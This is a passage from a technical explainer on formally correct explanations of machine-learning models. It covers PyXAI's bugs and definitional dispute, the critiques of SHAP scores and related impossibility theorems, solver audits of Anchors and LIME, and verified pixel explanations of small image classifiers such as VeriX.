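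Suppose a forest of four trees classifies a tie as negative, but the program that explains it counts a tie as positive. Given an input with three positive votes, the program removes features from the explanation as long as the remaining ones guarantee at least two positive votes, and it returns a set that guarantees only two. Another input with the same values for those features may get exactly two positive votes, which the forest classifies as negative. The explanation then fails even if the solver returned a correct result for every query, because the queries described a forest with a different tie rule.

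PyXAI's developers expect such failures to become rarer as the number of trees grows. A tie between two answers cannot occur in a forest with an odd number of trees if each tree casts one vote. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.1.1 and published the critics' example as a file that users can run.

### Exact values or conditions

The developers argue that most of the remaining discrepancies arose because the critics tested PyXAI against the wrong definition. PyXAI builds its explanations from the conditions the trees test, such as "A is over 5", while the critics' definition uses the input's exact values, such as "A = 25".

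The developers' example is a forest that decides whether a patient may have a medication. A is the patient's age, and B is true if the patient has had a certain vaccine. The forest answers "positive" in exactly these cases:

(A > 5 ∧ ¬(A > 30)) ∨ (A > 5 ∧ ¬B)

The patient is 25 and unvaccinated, and the answer is positive. The two definitions give these explanations:

| | Exact values | Conditions |
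|---|---|---|
| Abductive | A = 25 | over 5 and not over 30; over 5 and unvaccinated |
| Contrastive | change A | become 5 or younger; become over 30 and vaccinated |

With exact values, the age alone is enough, because the forest approves every 25-year-old, vaccinated or not. Being unvaccinated is not enough, since the forest rejects an unvaccinated three-year-old. The age is therefore the only abductive explanation.

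The patient is over 5, not over 30, and unvaccinated. Being over 5 does not by itself guarantee approval, because the forest rejects a vaccinated 40-year-old. Adding either of the other two conditions guarantees approval, so there are two abductive explanations.

Each side has applied its own definition correctly, but the definitions give different results. The explanation "over 5 and unvaccinated" fails the critics' definition because the exact age alone would have been enough, which makes vaccination surplus. Under PyXAI's definition vaccination is not surplus, because removing it leaves only "over 5", which does not guarantee the answer. The two sides disagree in the same way about the contrastive explanation "become over 30 and vaccinated", which changes two features even though changing age alone, to three for instance, also changes the answer.

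A doctor can learn from the explanation "A = 25" that the vaccine makes no difference at this patient's age, but nothing about patients of other ages. "Over 5 and not over 30" also covers a ten-year-old, so a doctor who knows that children must not have the medication can see that the model is wrong. The developers conclude that the doctor should probably withhold the medication from the 25-year-old as well. That goes further than the example supports, since the error concerns children, but the error is a good reason to trust the model less.

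PyXAI can also use such a discovery to correct the model. Audemard and colleagues describe a tree that grants a loan to a customer with an income of $25,000, although a bank employee knows that customers earning less than $30,000 should be refused. The employee supplies this rule, and the program changes only the answers that break it, without retraining the tree.

Conditions have a clearer advantage in contrastive explanations. "Change A" is correct but omits how to change it, and changing the age to 26 would have no effect. "Become over 30 and vaccinated" gives a target. The developers paraphrase it as waiting five years and getting vaccinated, but the patient would still be approved at exactly 30.

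Takemura and colleagues also define explanations in terms of conditions. Three of the four critics have themselves argued for general explanations. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, recommend that someone who will see only one explanation get the one that applies most broadly. Marques-Silva treats conditions as a legitimate extension of the definition that uses exact values. So the two sides disagree mainly about what PyXAI was supposed to compute.

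PyXAI's own documentation supports the critics on that question. Its *Sufficient Reasons* page defines an abductive explanation as a set of "characteristics" of the input such that every input sharing them gets the same answer. The page's example consists of exact values, A₁ = 4 and A₄ = 1. The reply, however, says that PyXAI does not base its explanations on the characteristics of the input. A user who had read only the documentation would have expected the critics' definition.

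However, only the failures of minimality can depend on which definition one uses. If a set of conditions guarantees an answer, the exact values of the features it mentions also guarantee it, because those values satisfy the conditions. An explanation that fails to guarantee the answer under the critics' definition therefore also fails under PyXAI's.

### Conditions that depend on each other

Conditions on the same feature are logically connected. For example, anyone over 30 is also over 5. A solver that treats each condition as a separate true-or-false variable doesn't account for these connections, so explanations over conditions need them added as premises. PyXAI's developers call these premises a domain theory.

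A small forest shows what can go wrong without one. Its three trees vote on the same medication, and the majority decides:

- One tree votes no if the patient is 5 or younger.
- One tree votes no if the patient is over 30.
- One tree votes no if the patient is vaccinated.

All three approve an unvaccinated 25-year-old. Without a domain theory, the solver can treat the patient as both 5 or younger and over 30, which produces two votes against. The program would then report that a change of age alone could lead to a refusal. No age can do this, because at most one of the two age conditions can fail at a time, so a refusal would also require the patient to be vaccinated.

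A missing theory can thus make a contrastive explanation false, but at worst it makes an abductive one longer than necessary, as with the rule about known authors in the previous section. Here "unvaccinated" is enough to guarantee approval, because the two trees that test age never both vote no. Without the theory, the program adds an unnecessary age condition.

The critics had published two contrastive explanations of this false kind, one for a random forest and one for boosted trees. PyXAI's developers answer that neither appears when the domain theory is active "as it should be". With the theory active, PyXAI gives a condition on a different feature for the random forest, which they say is correct. Yet Audemard and colleagues had presented theories as an option, useful for shortening abductive explanations and avoiding impossible contrastive ones. Their short sample program generates both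 kinds of explanation without activating a theory. If correctness depends on a setting, users need to know they must switch it on.

Some parts of a theory are safer to assume than others. Arithmetic guarantees one of Audemard and colleagues' examples, that anyone aged at least 21 is also at least 18. Another example, that a person is "of age" exactly when they are at least 18, depends on the country's law and on how the data were recorded.

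Even a correct theory leaves a choice between explanations. A June 2026 PyXAI notebook explains why a forest approves an applicant who earns $33,000 and has a permanent position. The forest approves anyone with an income above $20,000 or a permanent position. "Income above $30,000" is sufficient for approval, and its only condition can't be removed, so it qualifies as an abductive explanation. But "income above $20,000" is just as short and covers more people. The notebook introduces a type of explanation that uses the theory to select the most general reasons, which excludes the $30,000 one. The problem can be much larger in models with many connected features. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024) finds that ignoring the connections can multiply the number of explanations exponentially, many of them redundant.

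### Explaining the wrong model

An explainer can also fail by loading the model incorrectly, before any reasoning begins. PyXAI's *Release Notes* list a fix for such an error in version 2.0.0. XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees, adds a starting value to the sum of the trees' outputs. Newer versions of XGBoost store this value differently, and PyXAI had been producing wrong predictions and explanations for models trained with them.

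Suppose the trees' outputs add up to −0.6 and the starting value is 0.85. The total is 0.25, so the model predicts "positive". An explainer that leaves out the starting value would try to explain why the model predicted "negative". Comparing the two programs' predictions would expose this error. But if both totals had the same sign, the predictions would agree and the explanation could still be wrong.

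### An explainer with a proof of correctness

Testing can find bugs in an explainer but cannot show that none remain. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*, Hurault and Marques-Silva (2023) instead used the proof assistant Coq to prove an explainer correct. They chose algorithms for monotonic classifiers, in which a higher feature value never lowers the predicted class.

In *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021) give the example of admission to a master's course in computer science. In a simplified version, the course accepts students who have a relevant degree and either an exam mark of at least 60 or at least one year of work experience. One successful applicant has the degree, a mark of 75 and two years of experience.

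*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) sets out the algorithm, which needs no solver. The algorithm keeps two copies of the input. To test whether it can leave a feature free, it gives that feature its lowest possible value in one copy and its highest in the other. If the model's predictions for the two copies differ, the algorithm restores the feature's original value in both.

| Feature tested | Answer to the low copy | Answer to the high copy | Decision |
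|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | no degree, mark 75, 2 years: rejected | degree, mark 75, 2 years: accepted | restore |
| Exam mark | degree, mark 0, 2 years: accepted | degree, mark 100, 2 years: accepted | leave free |
| Work experience | degree, mark 0, 0 years: rejected | degree, mark 100, 40 years: accepted | restore |

The abductive explanation is the degree and the two years of experience. Every student with these values lies between the final low copy and the final high copy. The model is monotonic and accepts both copies, so it must accept everyone in between.

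Hurault and Marques-Silva used Coq to check the general form of this argument for every monotonic classifier and every input. They then proved that the same algorithms work for a larger family, the stable classifiers. They extracted the program that computes the explanations from the proofs, which is possible because a proof that every input has an explanation can contain a method for finding it. Nobody has to rewrite the algorithm by hand, which could introduce a mistake like PyXAI's tie-break. Their experiments showed that the extracted program scales well, though they call the work an initial effort.

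The proof assumes that the classifier is monotonic, and the result can be absurd when it is not. The developers' medication forest is not monotonic, because it refuses a vaccinated patient aged 3, approves one aged 25 and refuses one aged 40. If we apply the algorithm to the 40-year-old anyway, it leaves the age free, because the forest refuses vaccinated patients at both age 0 and age 100. It then compares an unvaccinated newborn with a vaccinated 100-year-old. The forest refuses both, so the algorithm leaves vaccination free too. It returns an empty explanation, which would mean that the forest refuses everyone, even though it approves the 25-year-old. Random forests and boosted trees are not monotonic in general, so a certified explainer for most of the models that PyXAI handles would need a different algorithm and a new proof.

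## SHAP scores and other numerical rankings of importance

A set of features that guarantees a model's answer does not rank those features by importance. Many users want a ranking, and the usual way to provide one is to give each feature a number. The best-known tool for this is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Their paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, according to a count quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026). Unlike LIME's scores, SHAP's have an exact definition, so a calculation of them can be right or wrong. The dispute is about what a reader may conclude from a correctly calculated score.

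### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose Ann would earn 10 alone, Bob would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 50. If Ann starts and Bob joins her, she adds 10 and he adds 40. If Bob starts, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives Ann 20 and Bob 30, which are their Shapley values.

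With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is what the group S earns, and the sum runs over every group S that does not include player i. The second bracket is what i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley showed that only this division meets a short list of conditions. For example, players who add equally to every group get equal shares, and a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. But the conditions do not determine v. Someone has to choose it, and a different choice gives different values.

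In SHAP, the players are the features of one input, and v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in group S keep their values from that input and the others vary. The scores therefore add up to the model's output for that input minus its average output. The number of groups doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP usually estimates the scores from a sample of groups.

### A deciding feature that scores zero

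Létoffé and colleagues test this definition on a model with two features, each 0 or 1. Suppose, for example, that the model sets the percentage points a lender adds to a customer's interest rate. Let x₁ be 1 for a fixed-rate loan and 0 for a variable-rate one, and let x₂ be 1 for a new customer and 0 for an existing one.

| | Existing customer (x₂ = 0) | New customer (x₂ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Variable rate (x₁ = 0) | −1/2 | 3/2 |
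| Fixed rate (x₁ = 1) | 1 | 1 |

A new customer takes a fixed-rate loan and pays 1 extra point. The type of loan guarantees this by itself, so {x₁} is the only abductive explanation, and it is also the only contrastive one. To find the SHAP scores, we need the expected output for each group of fixed features, with all four combinations equally likely:

| Features fixed | Expected output |
|---|---|
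| none | (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | (3/2 + 1) / 2 = 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

There are two orders in which to fix the features:

| Order | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
| Average (the SHAP score) | **0** | **1/4** |

The type of loan, which alone determines the customer's rate, scores 0. Being a new customer scores 0.25, although it makes no difference to anyone with a fixed rate. A customer who relied on these scores might ask the lender to accept an old account as proof that they are not new, but their rate would stay the same.

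The mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) replaces −1/2 and 3/2 with 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, for any nonzero α. The score of x₁ is then 0 and the score of x₂ is α, so α = 100 gives the irrelevant feature a score of 100. Létoffé and colleagues also construct versions with real-valued features and a continuous output, so sudden jumps in the model cannot be the cause.

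### What the zero means

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the score correctly measures an average. Learning that the loan has a fixed rate raises the expected output by a quarter of a point if one knows nothing else about the customer, and lowers it by the same amount if one already knows that the customer is new. These changes average to 0. The 0.25 for x₂ is also correct, because new customers do pay more on average. An analyst who wants to divide the gap between this customer's rate and the average rate can legitimately use these scores to do so.

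If we read the scores as statements about what this customer's rate depends on, the zero is false, because switching to a variable rate would raise the charge from 1 point to 1.5. The 0.25 is also false, since new customers pay more on average only because of variable-rate loans, and this customer does not have one.

The arithmetic in the example is correct, and the critics agree. Marques-Silva states that the theory of Shapley values is not incorrect, and places the flaw in the choice of expected output for v. Whether that choice is a flaw depends on what the scores are for. The reading that the critics attack does appear in earlier work by advocates of Shapley values for explanation. Marques-Silva quotes a 2010 paper in which two early advocates, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, promised that the scores would show every effect that a feature might have on the model's output. In the example,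 the effects of x₁ cancel, so its score reflects none of them. Shapley's conditions guarantee a zero score for a feature that never changes the expected output, but they don't guarantee that a feature with a zero score has no effect.

A score can also be too high, even when the output is only yes or no. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) gives a function that works like an alarm. It sounds when a master switch and exactly two of three sensors are on. When the switch and all three sensors are on, the alarm is silent, and turning the switch off would not change that. The switch is therefore irrelevant to the silence, yet its score of 0.17 is the largest in absolute value, while each sensor scores −0.12.

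To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang computed the scores for all 65,536 functions with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, at each of their 16 possible inputs. Call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. The percentages below are the shares of functions that have the problem for at least one input:

| Problem | Functions affected |
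|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% |

These figures overstate how often a user would encounter each problem. The last problem arose in 1,664 of more than a million combinations of function and input. Trained models are also not a random selection of functions, so although the count proves that the mismatch is widespread in principle, it doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

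### A game of sufficient sets

Since the critics object only to v, they keep Shapley's formula and replace v. Their first replacement was the probability of getting the same answer, instead of the expected output. This fixes the interest-rate example, where x₁ now scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0, but not the alarm example, where the scores change sign and keep their sizes.

Létoffé and colleagues describe the current proposal, which sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the answer and to 0 otherwise. In the interest-rate example, adding x₁ makes an insufficient group sufficient in both orders, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. The same formula measures voting power, where a member's score depends on how often that member's vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

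Under this definition, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. If adding a feature to a group makes the group sufficient, the enlarged group contains an abductive explanation, and that explanation must include the added feature. So only relevant features can score above zero. Conversely, each feature in an abductive explanation completes it in some ordering of the features, so it gets a positive score.

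The scores also rank the features when there are several explanations. For the long follow-up by an unknown author in the discussion-site example, either the length alone or the thread and author together guarantee the answer "skips". Length completes a sufficient set in four of the six orders, and the thread and the author do so in one order each, so their scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The tree tested only the length of that post, but the thread and author still get credit because the new scores are based on sufficiency, which does not depend on how the model reached its answer.

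Unlike SHAP's scores, they are also never negative, so they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For numerical outputs, someone must also choose how large a change counts as a different answer. In the interest-rate example, the scores were 1 and 0 when any difference counted. If differences of up to half a point do not count, being new is also sufficient, because a new customer pays either 1 or 1.5 points. Each feature then scores 1/2.

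Computing the scores exactly is an open problem, and no fast method exists. A prototype called nuSHAP estimates them by sampling orders of the features. With the settings in the published experiments, each estimate has at least a 98.5% probability of being within 0.0015 of the true value. For complex models, though, nuSHAP tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so the guarantee applies to the score for that sample, not the score for the model.

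Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' rankings on 11 datasets, giving both tools the same samples. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common, and which here covered the top five features and gave the most weight to the highest. These are the averages when SHAP's scores are ranked by size, whatever their sign:

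| Model | Datasets | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | iris, mux6 | 0.84, 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | adult, corral | 0.31, 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours | connect-4, spambase, spectf | 0.19, 0.42, 0.19 |
| Boosted trees | clean1, coil2000, dna | 0.17, 0.08, 0.43 |
| Neural network | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00 |

They conclude that the two sets of results have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the decision trees but fair for the image model. The tools estimate different quantities, so low agreement does not by itself show that SHAP calculates badly. The corral and mux6 datasets help to separate poor calculation from the difference in definitions. Each has six yes-or-no features, which give 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained almost all of them. Sampling can therefore explain little of the disagreement there, and most of it probably comes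 from the definitions. On MNIST, the samples averaged about 2,930 images of 784 pixels each, a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Speed was not a serious obstacle for nuSHAP. On MNIST, it took 49 seconds per explanation, compared with 281 for SHAP. On the smallest datasets, it took about 1.5 seconds, while SHAP finished almost instantly.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Importance rankings can also be unstable when features are collinear, meaning correlated with each other, and changing v cannot fix this. In lending, for example, a model can predict well by relying mostly on income or mostly on the ratio of debt to income, and which one it relies on may depend on the random numbers used in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It also proves that no ranking of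 collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

Let φⱼ(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, for example the average absolute value of the feature's SHAP scores over a dataset.

- A ranking is *faithful* to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is *complete* if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

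The theorem also assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property.

Suppose model f scores income above the debt ratio and model f′ scores the debt ratio above income. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and stability requires the same order for both models. Putting income first is unfaithful to f′, and putting the debt ratio first is unfaithful to f. Therefore, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

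This argument does not depend on the theorem's assumption that the ranking is complete. By the definition above, a ranking faithful to f must put income first, and one faithful to f′ must put the debt ratio first. No single ranking can do both, even if ties are allowed, because a tie does not put income first. The paper's slogan, "Pick Two", therefore holds only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may leave the order of two features open but must never reverse the order of their scores. Ties are then compatible with both models, and completeness rules them out.

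Caraker and colleagues recommend using ties in practice. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models and averages the features' SHAP scores. They report that this keeps reversals below 1%. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may be a poor description of the one model a bank uses.

They also checked their work in the proof assistant Lean, with 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The impossibility theorem uses none of these axioms. It assumes the Rashomon property, so Lean verifies that no ranking meets all three conditions if the property holds. Lean does not check whether every hypothesis is needed, or whether real training procedures have the property. Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that they do. If the data and the training procedure treat two features alike, each feature should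 rank higher half the time. They acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

Caraker and colleagues derive their numerical predictions from axioms with checked proofs, but the predictions don't closely match trained models. According to one theorem about boosted trees, if two features have correlation ρ, the one the model happens to choose first has 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. For ρ = 0.9 the ratio is 5.26, but in trained models the first feature appeared in only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on the depth of the trees. The axioms simplify how boosted trees learn, and Caraker and colleagues call such results order-of-magnitude predictions. The formalization was still useful, because it exposed two inconsistencies in their original axioms that informal review had missed.

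The definitions also limit whom the theorem affects. It concerns importance across a whole dataset, so it does not directly cover the explanation of a single decision. Sorting the scores of a single model's features always ranks them faithfully, in the paper's sense. A lender's stated reason for a refusal could change with the random seed, as Caraker and colleagues warn, but each reason may be correct for the model that made the decision, because retraining produces a different model. The theorem matters most to someone who wants to use a model to learn which of two correlated factors is more important in the world. It does not apply if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the procedure favours some features by design.

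### Earlier impossibility theorems

An older result limits what scores reveal about even one fixed model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are "complete" in a different sense, which is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. The methods are also "linear", meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

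For example, if a model has one feature, with an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). One such model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps rising. Another's rises from 0 to 2 halfway, falls to 1 at the input, and keeps falling. Both get a score of 1, so a user who sees only the score cannot tell which model it came from, even though raising the feature would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

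Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for classes of models that contain many functions made of straight pieces, such as neural networks of reasonable size. For such classes, no method of interpreting complete and linear scores is reliably better than random guessing at telling whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether small changes to the feature have any effect. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a proof that scores cannot be both complete and linear, although SHAP scores are both.

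"Reliably" here means for every model in the class, so a user who knows more about the model, for example that it is linear, can do better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in experiments on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The interest-rate example shows why that inference is unsafe. They propose stating the question exactly and running the model many times on suitably altered inputs.

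*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives another impossibility result from much simpler functions, with a single group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for whole groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail.

### Solver tests of Anchors and LIME

Some popular tools return rules instead of scores, and a solver can test a rule directly. The main example is Anchors, by Marco Túlio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, who also created LIME. Its rules have the form "if these features have these values, the model gives this answer". Marques-Silva quotes their 2018 description of an anchor as a rule for which changes to the input's other features "do not matter". Taken literally, this is the same guarantee that an abductive explanation provides.

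The technical definition is weaker, because it allows a rule to have exceptions. An early version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defines a rule's precision as the share of inputs fitting the rule that get the same answer, with inputs drawn from a chosen distribution. The program estimates precision by sampling and looks for a short rule whose precision is probably high.

In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) tested whether explanations of boosted trees hold when read literally as rules. They used a solver to search for an input that fits the rule but gets a different prediction. If there was none, they checked the rule for unnecessary conditions. In their introductory example, a small model classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this by the absence of hair, milk, teeth and fins. A toad in the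 same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. An explanation that does guarantee "reptile" needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

The results for the five datasets, as Marques-Silva summarized them in 2023, were:

| Dataset | No guarantee | Guarantee with surplus conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| lending (loans) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
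| rcdv (reoffending) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| german (credit) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

LIME returns weights, so the auditors treated the features it selected as if they formed a rule. LIME included unnecessary features more often than Anchors did, and neither tool was consistently better at avoiding rules that don't guarantee the prediction. The test is harsher for LIME because a linear approximation of a model near one input doesn't imply that any set of features is sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

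The percentages count any rule with at least one exception as a failure, so a rule that holds for 95% of the inputs it covers (the default target for Anchors in a later test) counts the same as one that holds for half of them. The solver also searched all combinations of feature values, including impossible ones. Marques-Silva acknowledges this objection and reports that later tests, which used background knowledge to exclude such combinations, gave less negative results on average. But he also cites work that estimated how many exceptions the rules have and found a significant chance of a wrong answer.

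*Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) compared Anchors with methods that compute a rule's precision exactly from the tree, in a test that allowed rules to have exceptions from the start. Anchors failed to produce rules that were both short and precise, even when the test drew inputs uniformly to make the comparison fairer. Its rules also often included features that the tree had not tested on the input's path, and a faithful explanation of the tree's decision would leave those out.

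## Proved explanations of image classifiers

An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and returns a label such as "road work". Its features are the pixels, and the definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations apply unchanged. Neural networks of a common type can be written exactly as a formula, so a solver can prove that the values of certain pixels guarantee the label. But the proofs quickly become too slow as networks grow, and researchers have made them practical mainly by proving weaker guarantees.

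### A network as a set of inequalities

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The usual choice in this research is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units are enough to detect an edge in an image of two pixels, whose brightnesses p and q lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

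a = ReLU(p − q)

b = ReLU(q − p)

At most one of the two units is above zero, so a + b is the difference in brightness. Suppose the network outputs "edge" if a + b is more than 0.5. For an image with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the difference is 0.8, so the output is "edge".

ReLU is made of two straight pieces, and a variable z that must be 0 or 1 can switch between them. The encoding in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) turns the first unit into four inequalities:

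- a ≥ p − q
- a ≥ 0
- a ≤ p − q + (1 − z)
- a ≤ z

If z is 1, the first and third inequalities force a to equal p − q, so the unit is on. If z is 0, the second and fourth force a to be 0, and the first then requires that p − q is not positive, so the unit is off. The other unit gets its own four inequalities and switch. Solvers for mixed integer linear programming (MILP) accept this kind of problem, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers.

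To test whether q alone guarantees "edge", we fix q at 0.1, let p take any value from 0 to 1, and add the constraint a + b ≤ 0.5, which means the answer is not "edge". The solver finds a counterexample such as p = 0.1, a uniformly dark image. The same test shows that p alone doesn't guarantee "edge" either, so the only abductive explanation contains both pixels.

Once every switch has a value, only linear inequalities remain, and solvers handle those quickly. But 20 units have about a million combinations of switch settings. Programs that verify networks avoid trying most of them by using branch and bound, a method that *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes step by step. The verifier first calculates rough limits on the network's output over all the allowed images, and stops if they settle the question. Otherwise it picks one unit,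 treats "on" and "off" as separate problems, and calculates tighter limits for each. In the worst case, every undecided unit still doubles the work. The deletion algorithm needs one such query per pixel, or 784 for a 28 × 28 image.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018), which introduced the term, illustrated the idea with neural networks that had one hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and told two handwritten digits apart. Marques-Silva, a co-author, wrote in 2026 that there had been "no observable improvements since then" for explanations that cover every possible input of a complex network.

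Gomes and colleagues sped up the method by up to 89.26%. Before each call to the solver, they calculate an interval for every unit from the intervals of its inputs. Sometimes the output intervals alone are enough to prove that a feature is unnecessary. Otherwise, the intervals can still remove switches. For example, if q is fixed at 0 in the toy network, p − q cannot be negative, so the first unit equals p, the second is always 0, and neither needs a switch.

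A reduction of 89.26% makes the computation about nine times faster. If each extra undecided unit doubles the time, the faster method can handle about three more units in the same time. Marques-Silva's remark is therefore too strong about speed, but it still seems fair about the size of network that anyone can explain this way.

### Guarantees within a distance

The usual concession is to consider only images close to the one being explained. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, proposed it as a remedy for the poor scalability of formal explanations, especially for deep networks. A set of pixels X is now sufficient if

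∀x. [(xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) ∧ (|xⱼ − vⱼ| ≤ ε for every j)] → κ(x) = κ(v)

The new condition says that no pixel differs from the original image v by more than ε.

The restriction connects explanations to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a network labels differently from the originals. A set X is sufficient exactly when no adversarial example within ε leaves all the pixels in X unchanged. Programs that search for adversarial examples, or prove that there are none, can therefore compute explanations. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024) describes this as significant because such programs have improved remarkably, while earlier explainers could handle only a few tens of units.

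The choice of ε can change the explanation completely. These are the results for the toy image with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1:

| Largest change allowed (ε) | Smallest difference in brightness if one pixel varies | If both vary | Explanation of "edge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | empty |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | {p} or {q} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | {p, q} |

At 0.1 the explanation is empty, because no permitted change alters the answer. The answer still depends on the pixels, because at 0.2 changing both can alter it. Changing either one alone cannot, so the explanation depends on which pixel the algorithm tries first.

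Restricted explanations also lose the consistency that unrestricted ones have. Suppose a second image has p = 0.35 and q = 0.1, and the network labels it "no edge". If p can vary by up to ε = 0.2, the difference is at most 0.45, so q = 0.1 is a sufficient reason for "no edge", just as it was for "edge" in the first image. Both guarantees are correct because the "edge" one covers values of p from 0.7 to 1 and the "no edge" one covers values from 0.15 to 0.55. Quoting the explanations without those ranges gives the same reason for opposite answers, as the bank did to the two friends who applied for loans.

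The proof guarantees that the label will stay the same if the pixels outside the explanation change by up to ε, in any combination. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or other photographs that share the listed pixels. It also does not show that the label is right, since the same procedure works equally well on misclassified images.

### How VeriX explains an image

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applies the deletion algorithm to images, with the verifier Marabou in place of the solver. Its program first ranks the pixels by sensitivity, which is how much the network's confidence changes when a pixel is set to black or inverted. Then it tries to free the pixels one by one, starting with the least sensitive. For each pixel it has to keep, it stores the verifier's counterexample, an altered image with a different label.

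Wu and colleagues tested the program on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Both networks were tiny. The one for digits had two hidden layers of ten ReLU units and was right 92% of the time. The one for signs had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter all over the image, followed by 20 ReLU units. The table gives the average size of an explanation and the time to compute it:

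| Method | MNIST (28 × 28 pixels, ε = 5%) | GTSRB (32 × 32 pixels, ε = 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 pixels, 175 seconds | 357 pixels, 854 seconds |
| VeriX, random order | 294 pixels, 157 seconds | 384 pixels, 814 seconds |
| Anchors | 495 pixels, 13 seconds | 558 pixels, 26 seconds |
| LIME | 433 pixels, 9 seconds | 453 pixels, 8 seconds |

The order in which VeriX checks the pixels affects the size of the explanation but not its correctness. VeriX's explanations were much smaller than those of the heuristic tools but took longer to compute.

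Wu and colleagues also pasted explanations from Anchors onto other images from the same dataset. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for signs kept their label through all 1,000 changes of background. The paper lists VeriX as 100% robust alongside these results, but that figure refers to changes of at most 5% or 0.5% per pixel. VeriX's guarantee doesn't cover a new background, which changes pixels by far more.

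They also explained a network that uses a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. Since the output is a number, the guarantee is that the estimate stays within a set tolerance. The explanations mostly follow the painted lines, but some include bare tarmac at the bottom of the picture, apparently because the network also uses the absence of a line. Wu and colleagues suggest that the 5% limit covers modest changes in brightness due to weather. That does not follow from the proof, which holds the pixels in the explanation fixed, because a passing cloud would darken those pixels too.

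### Larger networks

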